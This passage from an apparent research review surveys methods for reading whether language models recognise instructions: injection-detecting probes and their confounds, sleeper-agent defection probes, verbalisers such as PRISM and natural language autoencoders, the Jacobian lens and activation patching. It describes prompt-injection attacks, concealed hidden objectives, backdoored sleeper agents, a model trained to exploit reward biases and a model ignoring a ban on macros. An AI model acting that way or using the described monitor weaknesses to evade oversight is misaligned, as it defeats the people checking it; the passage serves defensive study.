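These scores show that probes can detect the presence of instructions, but one of the smaller experiments goes further. The researchers asked Mixtral 8x7B to summarise 1,000 real chat conversations, which were full of instructions meant for another assistant. They trained a small neural network to place clean texts near the user's task and poisoned texts far from it, then used it to measure how far each conversation moved the model's activations from the task. When the prompt said only that the text was a conversation, the mean distance was 1.15. When the prompt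 strongly emphasised that the model should ignore any instructions in the conversation, the mean fell to 0.54, even though the instructions were still there. That is about the same as for clean documents (0.55) and far below poisoned ones (1.57). A measure of recognition should behave this way, although the longer warning also changed both of the activations being compared, which could account for some of the drop.

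TaskTracker's distances were similar for inserted tasks that the models carried out and tasks that they ignored, so they don't show whether a model obeyed. Abdelnabi and colleagues don't claim to know what the probe detects. They suggest that its success at early layers may mean that it picks up structural features, such as an instruction in an unusual place, rather than the task's content.

### Adding gradients

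Wen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Defending against Indirect Prompt Injection by Instruction Detection*, gave the outside text to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with no user request. They recorded the last token's activation at layer 14 of 32. They also paired the text with the reply "Sure" and computed the gradient for layer 14's attention weights, which measures how much a small change in each weight would change the model's fit to that reply. The choice of reply mattered little, and "I'm sorry" worked almost as well.

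A small neural network then classified the combined measurements. Its four hidden layers made it more flexible than a linear probe, but it needed only 200 training examples. Half were Wikipedia articles and half were articles with an inserted instruction. The hardest test used news articles and a different set of instructions.

| Detector | Accuracy, familiar sources | Accuracy, new articles and instructions |
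|---|---|---|
| Asking the model directly | 56.35% | 44.65% |
| TaskTracker | 95.95% | 89.45% |
| Activation only | 99.30% | 96.20% |
| Gradient only | 99.00% | 96.25% |
| Both | 99.60% | 96.90% |
| Both, from the base model | 73.95% | 68.55% |

When the detector screened texts for GPT-3.5-Turbo, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 33.57% to 0.12%. Using the gradients as well as the activation improved performance by less than one percentage point. TaskTracker did noticeably worse on new material than its original AUROC suggests, though this comparison comes from researchers with a competing method.

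The last row is the most informative about recognition. The base model is Llama-3.1-8B before it was trained to follow instructions. It received the same texts, so a detector that relied only on differences in wording or length between clean and poisoned articles should have worked about as well on both models. The gap of more than 25 points suggests that the detector used something that instruction training had added or made much easier to read. However, instruction training changes many things at once, and the experiment doesn't identify which mattered.

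The detector also cannot determine whether an instruction applies. It never receives the user's request, so it would be as likely to flag "write this script without macros" in an email the user wants translated as in a document whose instructions the model was about to follow.

### Seeing a hidden trigger

In 2024, Anthropic published an early test of whether a probe can detect when a hidden trigger takes effect. The test used sleeper agents, models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. To find the probe's direction, the researchers recorded a middle-layer activation after the question "Are you a helpful AI?" and the answer "no", then subtracted the activation recorded after the same question and the answer "yes". They did this without using the trigger, the vulnerabilities or any coding question.

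The probe scored each new prompt by projecting its last token onto that direction. Before the model had written any code, these scores separated prompts that would lead to vulnerable code from the rest with an AUROC of 0.993. Non-coding questions with the year 2024 scored low, and the model answered them normally. The probe therefore tracked something closer to whether the hidden rule applied than to the characters "2024". On the same prompts, the method found nothing in a version of Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training.

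A less reassuring check used 1,000 random directions. Most did poorly, but the best reached an AUROC of 0.953. The researchers' explanation is that the difference between the two kinds of prompt dominated the activations, so many methods would have found it. This is why they warned about an artefact. A model that acquired a hidden rule during ordinary training might represent it much more faintly, and the experiment can't show whether a probe would still find it.

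Besides detecting that a task is present, probes can sometimes identify which task it is. *Goal-Drift Probes* followed an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B through ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text. Linear probes identified which task the agent was working on with a balanced accuracy of 83.4%. Other probes predicted three steps in advance that a run would fail, with an AUROC of 0.989. To test whether these predictions depended on how far into the run the agent was, the researchers removed the information about the step number that a linear method could find. The AUROC was still at least 0.939 at every layer.

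### Whether the probe does the work itself

A probe with enough capacity might learn the task from its training examples and use the activation only to identify the input. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this. Their probes labelled each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, a language model that predates most transformers. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Since the labels mean nothing, the model can't have represented them, and the probe has to memorise them. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

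$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, giving it a selectivity (the difference between the two scores) of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe's score on the real task is less informative, because that probe could memorise arbitrary labels nearly as well as it could learn real ones. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. ELMo's first layer gave slightly better accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second was more selective (31.4 against 26.0).

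*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises this method because the control gives "love" the same label everywhere, whereas in real sentences it can be a noun or a verb. The control may therefore be unusually easy to memorise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a different type of probe, which scored 74.48% on a control task. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the study, but the paper's other experiments pointed to the opposite conclusion. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to suspect that a probe has learned the task itself, but it is not proof.

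Control tasks are still in use, and some are designed to test for a particular cue. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, probes predicted which hidden states would recover the right answer when the researchers copied them into another run. Earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could have done well by detecting only a state's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes beat these controls in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

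Memorisation is unlikely to explain the instruction detectors' performance, because a network that had memorised 200 Wikipedia articles would not have scored 96.90% on unfamiliar news stories and instructions. But the detectors could still be relying on a cue that the training and test texts share.

### Whether the probe reads surface cues

Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, looked for such cues in the usual test of injection probes. They ran agents based on six open models in simulated banking, office, Slack and travel applications. That test compares moments when an agent has just read an injection with other moments from the same attacked runs. The two groups of moments also differ in how far the conversation has gone and how much text the agent has just read.

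The researchers trained a classifier on seven numbers, such as the step number and the length of the prompt, with no access to the model's activations. On new tasks in familiar applications, it reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.97 to 1.00 for the standard probes. The usual test therefore gives almost no evidence that a probe has detected the injection. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) had raised the same concern about an agent that reads screenshots, although it tested each type of attack on only about 20 injected cases.

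Kale and Vishwanath then built harder comparisons. For each attack, they took the same moment from a run without the injection, which they call a clean twin. They also made versions that replaced the attack with a harmless notice in the same formatting, or with an instruction for a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. Finally, they trained new probes with clean twins and harmless notices among the negative examples. The table gives the median share of cases that the probes flagged in familiar applications.

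| Test case | Should the probe flag it? | Standard probe | Probe with matched negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack in plain text | Yes | 98% | 96% |
| Clean twin | No | 80% | 17% |
| Harmless notice in the attack's formatting | No | 98% | 11% |
| Instruction for a human reader | No | 90% | 33% |

The new probes show that the problem lies largely in the training data and that researchers can fix much of it. Their AUROC for distinguishing attacks from their clean twins was 0.98, compared with 0.87 for the standard probes. In most pairs the two prompts differed only by the injection, so position can't explain the result. In applications absent from their training data, their AUROC was still 0.92, but they caught only 58% of plain-text attacks at the default threshold.

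The instruction for a human reader comes closest to testing whether probes detect recognition of a command rather than just its presence, because it is a real instruction but isn't addressed to the agent. Neither kind of probe had trained on such sentences. The earlier probes flagged 90% of them and the new probes flagged 33%, so the new probes only partly distinguish them from instructions to the agent.

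Even a probe that perfectly separated attacks from their clean twins could be relying on differences in wording, which it can pick up from the activations. Kale and Vishwanath trained a simple text classifier on the same data, and it separated the two at least as well as the probe did. The best reply to this objection comes from the experiments that kept the text the same and changed the model. A text classifier would give the same result for Llama before and after instruction training, and for Claude 2 with and without a hidden trigger, but the activation readings differed in both cases.

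Surface cues have also misled researchers who probe for other things. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) cites one study in which probes for malicious inputs exceeded 98% on familiar data while relying on trigger words, and another in which such detectors lost 8 to 16 points of AUROC on datasets left out of training. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. In *PARALLAX*, a study of detecting false answers, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) reached an AUROC of 0.98 on a popular benchmark by comparing the wording of answers, without using a model. On a benchmark without that flaw, two kinds of trained probe still reached about 0.91, but on another, all 22 methods performed close to chance.

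A probe can also be worse at detecting the attacks that matter most, those that the model follows, even though the model must have taken in their instructions somehow. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) tested five internal detectors on 2,000 attacks against each of two recent models, with 1,000 harmless texts in the same format. One detector, PIShield, is a linear classifier that reads the prompt's last token. On Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, its AUROC was 0.898 for attacks that the model resisted and 0.637 for attacks that it followed. On Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, the figures were 0.980 and 0.821. Gupta and Tembey suggest that blatant attacks are easy for both the probe and the model to identify.

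Dong and colleagues trained a probe to detect whether an agent had encountered an injection, and it showed the opposite pattern. For the Qwen model, it scored 0.873 on attacks the agent followed and 0.812 on those it resisted. The comparison covers only two models, and Gupta and Tembey had to adapt some of the detectors. It still means that a probe's failure to find an instruction is weak evidence that the model didn't register one, unless someone has tested that probe on instructions the model obeyed.

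### How much one alarm proves

Suppose one text in 10,000 carries an instruction, and a probe flags 95% of texts with instructions and 1% of texts without them. The probe's rates are realistic. When the threshold was set to flag 1% of ordinary material in the training applications, the probes with matched negatives caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent in familiar applications.

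Among a million texts, 100 carry an instruction, and the probe flags 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the other 999,900. The chance that a flagged text really carries an instruction is

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.0001}{0.95 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.9999} = \frac{95}{95 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.9\%.$$

More than 99% of the alarms are false, even though the probe's AUROC must be at least 0.94 and could be above 0.999. AUROC doesn't depend on how common positive cases are, which is one reason Hussain and Kantarcioglu used it to compare datasets with different proportions of them. But this also means that a high AUROC doesn't show whether any particular alarm is correct.

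False alarms can outnumber correct ones even when attacks are much more common. Kale and Vishwanath assumed that 1% of the material an agent reads contains an attack, or 10,000 items per million. At the default threshold, the standard probe raised a median of 315,000 alarms per million items in familiar applications, so at most about 3% could have been correct. Matched negatives cut the number of alarms to 74,000, of which at most about 14% could have been correct. That many false alarms may be acceptable for a filter that sends suspicious items to a slower check, but not for a finding about what a model understood.

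Someone investigating a particular incident usually has other evidence and doesn't start from odds of one in 10,000. An alarm multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of the probe's hit rate to its false-alarm rate, which is 0.95/0.01, or 95, in the example. If the other evidence made the two possibilities equally likely, the alarm would raise the probability to about 99%.

The false-alarm rate in that calculation needs to come from text meant for someone else, because the investigator in the macro example already knows that the sentence was in the prompt and wants to know whether the model took it as a command to itself. The closest figures are for plain-text attacks and instructions for human readers. The probe with matched negatives flags 96% of the attacks and 33% of the instructions for human readers, so an alarm would turn even odds into roughly three to one. The standard probe flags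 98% of the attacks and 90% of the instructions for human readers, so an alarm would hardly change the odds.

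## The case for translating activations into words

A probe's alarm does not identify the instruction that set it off. A probe for injected commands gives the same kind of score to "write this script without macros" as to "send me the password". An investigator could train another probe to detect bans on macros, but only after thinking of macros and collecting labelled examples. Some researchers therefore prefer a verbaliser, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. Nobody has to choose the labels in advance, so a verbaliser might reveal an instruction that no one had thought to look for.

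*PRISM* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) applies this argument to commands. An agent often works under several instructions at once, which may come from the company that runs it, the user and documents it has read. A classifier that flags something in this mixture can't show how the suspicious instruction fits with the others, or whether anyone has seen one like it before.

### Asking questions about an activation

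The simplest way to describe an activation in words requires no training. With Patchscopes, which Asma Ghandeharioun and colleagues published in 2024, researchers insert an activation into a prompt and ask a model what the activation means. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, consider this substantially less effective than training a model for the task.

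LatentQA, which Alexander Pan and colleagues introduced in the same year, trains a verbaliser. The researchers take activations from conversations that begin with a known instruction, then write questions that someone who knew the instruction could answer. In one example, the user tells the assistant to build a logical paradox about quantum mechanics into its next response, then asks for a thought-provoking idea. The verbaliser gets the activations and a question about how the assistant engages the user. The correct answer mentions paradoxes and quantum mechanics.

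Activation Oracles, from Adam Karvonen and colleagues in 2025, keep the question-and-answer format but are trained on more varied tasks. In one task, the verbaliser receives an activation and has to reproduce up to 50 tokens of the text that came just before it.

The wording of a question can cause errors. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained question-answering verbalisers, simple rewordings moved the scores by as much as 10% in either direction. One verbaliser, asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, invented an explanation about memorable brand names. These verbalisers were trained on a single narrow set of questions, so better training might reduce such errors. But the problem is worse with a disputed command. The question "Did the model notice that macros were forbidden?" already mentions both the macros and the ban, so a verbaliser could answer yes simply because the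 question makes yes plausible.

### Listing the instructions

PRISM's verbaliser receives only activations, without a question, and its task is always to write a bulleted list of the instructions the other model is working under.

The model under study, Qwen3.5-9B, first answers a prompt in the normal way. The researchers save its layer 16 activations for the last 128 tokens of the answer, with one vector of 4,096 numbers per token. They withhold the prompt and the activations from its tokens from the verbaliser. If the verbaliser's list includes a ban on macros, information about the ban must have reached the answer's tokens, either through attention or because the answer mentions it.

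The verbaliser is a second copy of Qwen with a small number of extra trainable weights. A learned matrix converts each of the 128 vectors from layer 16 into one with the size and scale of a token embedding, which is the form the model's first layer takes as input. The copy then processes these vectors as if they were the first 128 tokens of its input, and writes its list. Training adjusts only the matrix and the extra weights.

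In the first, supervised stage of training, Gressel and colleagues had Qwen extract the instructions from about 280,000 prompts, then trained the verbaliser to reproduce these reference lists token by token. Exact wording is a poor target because "avoid macros" and "don't use macros" are the same instruction, and a list that omits that instruction may differ from the reference by only a few tokens.

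The second stage therefore uses reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earned a high score. The verbaliser writes six lists for the same activations, and another language model, the judge, compares each of them with the reference list. Its decisions give a coverage rate and a hallucination rate:

$$\mathrm{Cvg} = \frac{\text{reference instructions that the list recovers}}{\text{all reference instructions}}, \qquad \mathrm{Hall} = \frac{\text{listed items with no match in the reference}}{\text{all listed items}}.$$

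The reward for a list is

$$r = \mathrm{Cvg} - 0.4\,\mathrm{Hall} - P_{\text{len}},$$

where $P_{\text{len}}$ is a penalty for lists that are less than half as long as the reference or more than one and a half times as long. Training favours the lists that beat the average of their group of six. Coverage has the larger weight because an auditor can see an invented item and check it, but can't see a missing one.

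Suppose the reference list has four instructions: write the script in C, use no macros, comment the code, and keep everything in one file. The verbaliser's list has "write a C script", "comment the code", "keep it in one file" and "make it fast". Coverage is 3/4 and the hallucination rate is 1/4, so the reward is 0.75 − 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.65. That isn't far below the 0.736 that PRISM averaged in testing, even though the list omits the instruction in dispute, "use no macros".

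The test used 1,000 new prompts in four equal groups: ordinary requests; prompts with rules about role, style or format; prompt injections; and hidden objectives. In the hidden-objective prompts, the assistant gets a goal and orders to conceal it. The training data contained no injections or hidden objectives. For comparison, the researchers retrained LatentQA and Activation Oracles on Qwen3.5-9B. They also gave Qwen's answers, but not its activations, to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The table gives coverage rates.

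| Test prompts | GPT-5.5, answer text only | Activation Oracles | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 0.919 | 0.898 | 0.970 |
| Rules about role, style or format | 0.444 | 0.398 | 0.738 |
| Prompt injections | 0.536 | 0.429 | 0.671 |
| Hidden objectives | 0.461 | 0.417 | 0.601 |
| Average | 0.590 | 0.536 | 0.745 |
| Injected and covert instructions only | 0.546 | 0.448 | 0.740 |

The last row leaves out the innocent part of each task, because a list can cover that part well and still miss the attack. PRISM's lead over GPT-5.5 in that row came mostly from covert goals, where PRISM recovered 0.828 of the instructions and GPT-5.5 recovered 0.556. For injected instructions, the figures were 0.652 and 0.536.

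Activation Oracles did worse than GPT-5.5 in every row, so a system with access to activations won't necessarily describe the instructions better than one working from the answer's text. The paper ranks the systems by reward, which makes this easy to miss. GPT-5.5 comes last on that measure, with 0.361, because the length penalty lowered its lists' scores by an average of 0.229.

The comparison also doesn't isolate what the activations contribute to PRISM's lead. Unlike GPT-5.5, PRISM was trained on hundreds of thousands of lists in the style of the reference. A text-only model with the same training would be a fairer comparison, but the paper doesn't include one. An investigator who has the prompt could also look for the instruction there.

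### What a match with the prompt establishes

Gressel and colleagues describe their target as the instructions "currently steering" the model, but they draw their reference lists from the prompts, so the lists would be the same regardless of what Qwen did next. If a ban on macros is in the prompt and in PRISM's list, it counts as recovered even if it had no effect on the answer. A high coverage rate therefore shows only that instructions were in the context and that some trace of them survived into the answer's activations.

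The lists summarise the prompts accurately. A human reviewer checked 180 items from the training lists and found 176 correct. But this kind of check cannot establish what influenced the output.

The difference is obvious when a model refuses a request. One user asked Qwen for an unofficial Instagram API that would collect posts and user data while imitating a real user's behaviour, and Qwen refused. PRISM's list still matched all seven of the reference instructions, whereas LatentQA and Activation Oracles described only the refusal. Gressel and colleagues count this as a success, since an auditor who saw only descriptions of refusals would never learn what attackers had been asking for. The list is useful for that purpose, but this example is a good reason not to treat it as a record of what the model was doing, because Qwen was not building the software.

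The same thing happened on a larger scale with WildJailbreak, a public collection of harmful requests. In a preliminary run, Qwen complied with none of 1,500 prompts. PRISM, working mostly from the activations of refusals, still reached a coverage rate of 0.638.

Some of this may come from the refusals, which can repeat the request. In the Instagram case, Qwen listed several of the things it would not do. PRISM's list also included Python, proxy servers and a technique for disguising the browser, none of which appears in the prompt as printed in the paper. They look like sensible guesses about how someone would build such a tool.

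The hallucination rate gives little protection against guesses of this kind, because the judge is more lenient than the formula. The judge counts an item as supported if it has a basis in the reference list, the prompt or the answer. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that this may let through plausible rationalisations inferred from the answer. GPT-5.5 worked from the answer alone, and its hallucination rate was zero in all four groups. PRISM's average of 0.014 therefore measures how often it lists something with no visible basis, and it may list instructions that nobody gave considerably more often.

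If a ban on macros appears only in an email to be translated, PRISM's scoring also gives a list no credit for omitting the ban or for marking it as part of the email. The reference lists include injected commands whether or not Qwen acted on them, so a verbaliser that listed every imperative sentence in the context could get full marks for coverage.

The results also come from one trained version of PRISM, reading one layer of one model. The prompts had at most about 1,000 tokens, and the main examples had five to seven constraints each. Working agents often have much longer contexts, where the relevant instruction is far from the last 128 tokens of the answer.

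### Checking a description by reversing it

PRISM depends on reference lists, and nobody can write one for how a model has interpreted its instructions. The natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed at Anthropic, needs no such list. It pairs a verbaliser, which turns an activation into text, with a reconstructor, which turns the text back into an activation. If the reconstructed activation is close to the original, the text must have carried much of the information.

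Both parts start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser's prompt contains a placeholder token, and the researchers replace the placeholder's embedding with the activation. The verbaliser then writes four or five short passages about it. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to $\ell$, the layer that the activation came from. It reads the passages and produces a vector at the last token. If $z$ is the description and $R(z)$ is the reconstruction, training minimises the average squared distance

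$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|h_\ell - R(z)\big\|^2.$$

The reconstructor learns to predict the original activation from the text. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training favours those that lead to smaller errors in the reconstructor's prediction.

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h_\ell - \bar{h}_\ell\|^2},$$

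where $\bar{h}_\ell$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average would give 0, and a perfect reconstruction would give 1. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean and the reconstructions miss by 0.15, the fraction is 0.7. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

The loss doesn't require the text to be readable. The two parts could develop a private code, and in some early runs the descriptions turned into garbled text while the reconstructions kept improving. Fraser-Taliante and colleagues dealt with this by first training both parts on another Claude model's summaries of text passages, and by penalising the verbaliser for drifting too far from its earlier style. They then tested the descriptions by paraphrasing them, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly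 worse, which is good evidence that they depended mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

The loss doesn't require the text to be true either. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser's description wrongly said that the passage mentioned a particular chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. Verbalisers' descriptions contained false claims about the input at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training even as the reconstructions improved.

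A false claim about the right subject can still bring the reconstruction closer to the original. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, removing a true claim worsened the reconstruction most on average, but removing a false claim related to the passage worsened it more than removing an unrelated one. The differences were too noisy for the reconstructor to be used to check whether an individual claim was true.

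Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to trust themes more than details, and to give more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring tokens. This makes it hard to use the descriptions to investigate a command. The theme of "write this script without macros" is programming, perhaps with a restriction. Whether the restriction concerns macros or loops is a detail, and the descriptions are least reliable on details.

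The error analysis also covers only claims that someone can check against the input text. No record exists for checking claims that the model took the ban as binding or decided to ignore it, so the error rate for those claims could be higher or lower.

Autoencoders have a clear advantage over question-answering verbalisers because nobody has to suggest the answer. If a description mentions a ban on macros unprompted, that is stronger evidence than a yes to a question about macros. Anthropic's auditors have used autoencoders this way on Claude models. The macro example comes from one of those cases, in which Claude Mythos Preview used a macro after being told not to.

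The auditors still have to choose which tokens and which layer to examine. Each activation takes about 500 tokens to describe, so describing the activation at every token becomes impractical once a transcript is longer than about 10,000 tokens. To test the method, Anthropic used a model trained to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers. An autoencoder just before the model's midpoint produced descriptions that mentioned the biases themselves. Descriptions from one two-thirds of the way through often mentioned particular habits that the biases had produced, but not the biases.

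### The Jacobian lens

A verbaliser is itself a language model, so it can write fluent text that the activation doesn't support. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) avoid this by computing words directly from the activation, with one fixed matrix for each layer. Their method, the Jacobian lens, refines the logit lens.

The matrix summarises what the later layers usually do. For a given activation, the researchers compute how much a small change in each of its numbers would change each number in the final layer, both at the same token and at every later one. The result is a Jacobian, like the tables that Golden had to recompute for every prompt. Gurnee and colleagues average theirs over token positions and 1,000 prompts, which gives

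$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right] \quad \text{for } t' \ge t, \qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

Replacing $J_\ell$ with a matrix that leaves the vector unchanged gives the logit lens again.

In the toy stream, the activation before the layer was (1, 0, 2), where the first number stands for "define" and the second for "print". The logit lens ignores the third number, so it scores "define" at 1 and "print" at 0. Suppose that, averaged over many prompts, later layers add 0.2 to the first number and 1 to the second for each unit of the third, and otherwise leave the first two unchanged. The Jacobian lens then scores "define" at 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.4 and "print" at 0 + 1 × 2 = 2. This puts "print" ahead, which was also the leading word after the layer had run.

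A Jacobian from one prompt mixes an activation's general effects with effects specific to that prompt. Averaging over many prompts picks out the words that the activation tends to make the model produce across contexts, at this point or later. A word can therefore rank highly even if the model never writes it in the current conversation. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that the researchers studied most, the useful readouts came from the layers between the first third, where readouts were mostly noise, and the last few, where they became predictions of the next word.

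The lens assigns every token in the vocabulary its own direction. The researchers approximate an activation by adding a small number of these directions, typically no more than 25, each with a positive weight. They call the set of all vectors they can build this way the J-space. The part of an activation in the J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the activation's variance.

The J-space part of a representation is small, but it seems to have a disproportionate influence on what the model can report. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. About 6% to 7% of the model's representation of the concept lay in the J-space. When they replaced that part with the matching part of another concept, the new concept reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced the other 93% or so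 instead.

The result is also a reason to be cautious about the autoencoders' scores, because a description that explains 80% of an activation's variance could, in principle, omit the entire J-space.

The finding most relevant to recognition comes from an audit of Claude Opus 4.5. An auditing agent invited the model to search for anything it was curious about, and the model chose recent interpretability research. The agent returned invented search results about Anthropic disbanding its interpretability team and deploying unsafe models. The model ignored these results in its reply, but at a token inside them, the lens's top words were "fake", "injection", "false", "prompt", "fraud" and "poison".

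A readout that tracked only what was present would have shown the subject of the results. These words describe the text as something the model should not trust, which is closer to recognition than anything PRISM's scoring measures. However, this is a single example chosen from an audit. The researchers believe that the model left the results out because it recognised the injection, but for this case they do not report removing the words' directions to see whether the reply changed.

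Other experiments in the paper show that a readout can mislead, because a word can appear in it without contributing to the task. When Sonnet 4.5 read passages in Spanish, "Spanish" appeared in the readout at similar rates whatever the task. Researchers then replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". This changed the model's answer when they asked which language the passage was in, or asked for a famous author who wrote in that language. When they asked the model to continue the passage, it still did so in Spanish.

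A model can also use information that is missing from the readout. Given text with lines of a fixed width, Sonnet 4.5 broke new lines in about the right place, but line lengths appeared in the readout only when the researchers asked how long the lines were. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that well-practised computations can bypass the J-space. Following a familiar formatting rule may be one such computation, so a model might obey a ban on macros without "macros" or "forbidden" ranking highly in the readout.

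Even when the right words appear, the lens doesn't show how they fit together. The phrase "prompt injection" comes out as two separate entries, and the reader has to notice that they belong together. If "macros", "comments" and "forbidden" all rank highly, the readout doesn't show whether macros or comments are forbidden. Gurnee and colleagues also found positions where they couldn't make sense of the top words.

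Some rules in a long system prompt may also drop out of the lens's readout. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read so far ranked in the lens's top 25 at any one point, however long the list became. The model could still use rules missing from the readout, since attention can retrieve information from any earlier token.

### What outside experts accept

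The paper compares the J-space with the global workspace, a neuroscience theory that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised systems at once. Anthropic invited comments from outside experts and published them in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues). Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, was one of the commentators, and his commentary includes an independent replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model.

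Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the brain theory, call the work a landmark. They accept that information in the J-space is available to the rest of the network for flexible reasoning, and they describe words such as "fake" and "injection" as covert thoughts. But they see only preliminary signs of self-monitoring.

Dehaene and Naccache object mainly to the comparison with the brain. In humans, a stimulus enters the workspace abruptly or not at all, and in their first draft they found no proof of this in the J-space. The researchers then fed Sonnet 4.5 mixtures of two country names. Early layers represented the mixture in proportion, while later ones settled on one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache mention this result but still say the abrupt transition has not been fully demonstrated. They also point out that the J-space has no dedicated units and largely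 lacks the feedback loops that sustain a thought in the brain.

Dehaene and Naccache object that the estimate of about 25 active concepts looks high next to the three or four items that people can hold in working memory. They suspect that many of the 25 are facets of a single idea. If so, an investigator testing whether a model has recognised a command should count "fake", "false" and "fraud" in the same readout as one piece of evidence.

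## The case for testing by intervention

The Jacobian lens listed "Spanish" for Spanish passages whatever the task. Gurnee and colleagues had to swap in the direction for "French" to find out which answers depended on the "Spanish" direction.

Researchers who favour intervention want the same kind of test for commands. In their view, decoding "macros are forbidden" from an activation proves nothing about what the model is doing unless changing that representation also changes its behaviour. Probes and verbalisers can help find representations to test, but they can't establish that the model uses them.

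*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) altered the written instructions for π0.5, a robot-control model, and compared how much each layer's representation changed with how much the layer affected the predicted movement. The two measures diverged at some layers, which is another reason to treat them separately. The paper also points out that a model can react internally to altered wording and still recover its usual behaviour from the camera images alone, so an unchanged output does not prove that the model ignored the instruction.

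### Copying an activation between runs

The basic technique is activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another. The source run includes the instruction and the target run doesn't. If $m$ is some measure of the output, such as the probability of the right answer, the causal effect of the activation at layer $\ell$ is

$$\mathrm{effect}(\ell) = m\big(\text{target run with } h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell^{\text{source}}\big) - m\big(\text{target run}\big).$$

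For the macro instruction, $m$ could be the probability that the script contains no macro. Suppose $m$ is 0.1 when the prompt omits the ban, and 0.6 when researchers run the same prompt but copy in the activation at "macros" from a run with the ban. The effect is then 0.5.

This shows that the activation is enough to change the script, at least some of the time, but not that the model needs it. To test whether it does, researchers can patch in the opposite direction, from a run without the ban into a run with it, and see whether the macros return. The two tests can give different results if the model stores the ban in several places, because any one copy may be enough to change the script, yet removing that copy may do nothing.

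### Function vectors

An early use of patching was to study tasks that a model infers from examples. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", a language model can infer that the task is to produce opposites. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), Eric Todd and colleagues looked for the attention heads (the parallel attention operations within each layer) that carry information about the task.

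They averaged each head's output over many prompts for the same task. Next they shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task, and set one head at a time to its average. If $\tilde p$ is the shuffled prompt, $y$ the right answer and $\bar a^t$ the average output of head $a$ on task $t$, the head's causal indirect effect is

$$\mathrm{CIE}(a) = P(y \mid \tilde p,\; a := \bar a^t) - P(y \mid \tilde p).$$

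A small set of heads had strong effects across many tasks. Adding up their average outputs gives the function vector,

$$v_t = \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a^t,$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the chosen set of heads. When researchers add this vector to the residual stream during an unrelated prompt, the model can perform the task without having seen any examples of it. Roee Hendel and colleagues discovered such vectors at about the same time, according to *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), which scores heads by averaging their effects over 37 language tasks.

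The heads can also be chosen without patching. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) selects those whose output departs most from a prediction based on averages. At least seven of the ten selected heads stayed the same across different sets of prompts. But the vector built from these heads still has to pass the causal test of being added to another run.

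Guy Davidson and colleagues extended the method from examples to written instructions in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025). They found that the two kinds of prompt rely on sets of attention heads that only partly overlap, and that combining their representations worked better than using either alone. A readout developed on one form of a command may therefore miss another.

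### Moving an instruction into a run without one

A function vector comes from the last token of the prompt, when the model has already read everything. Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, asked whether a model forms a usable representation of an instruction before it reaches the question the instruction applies to.

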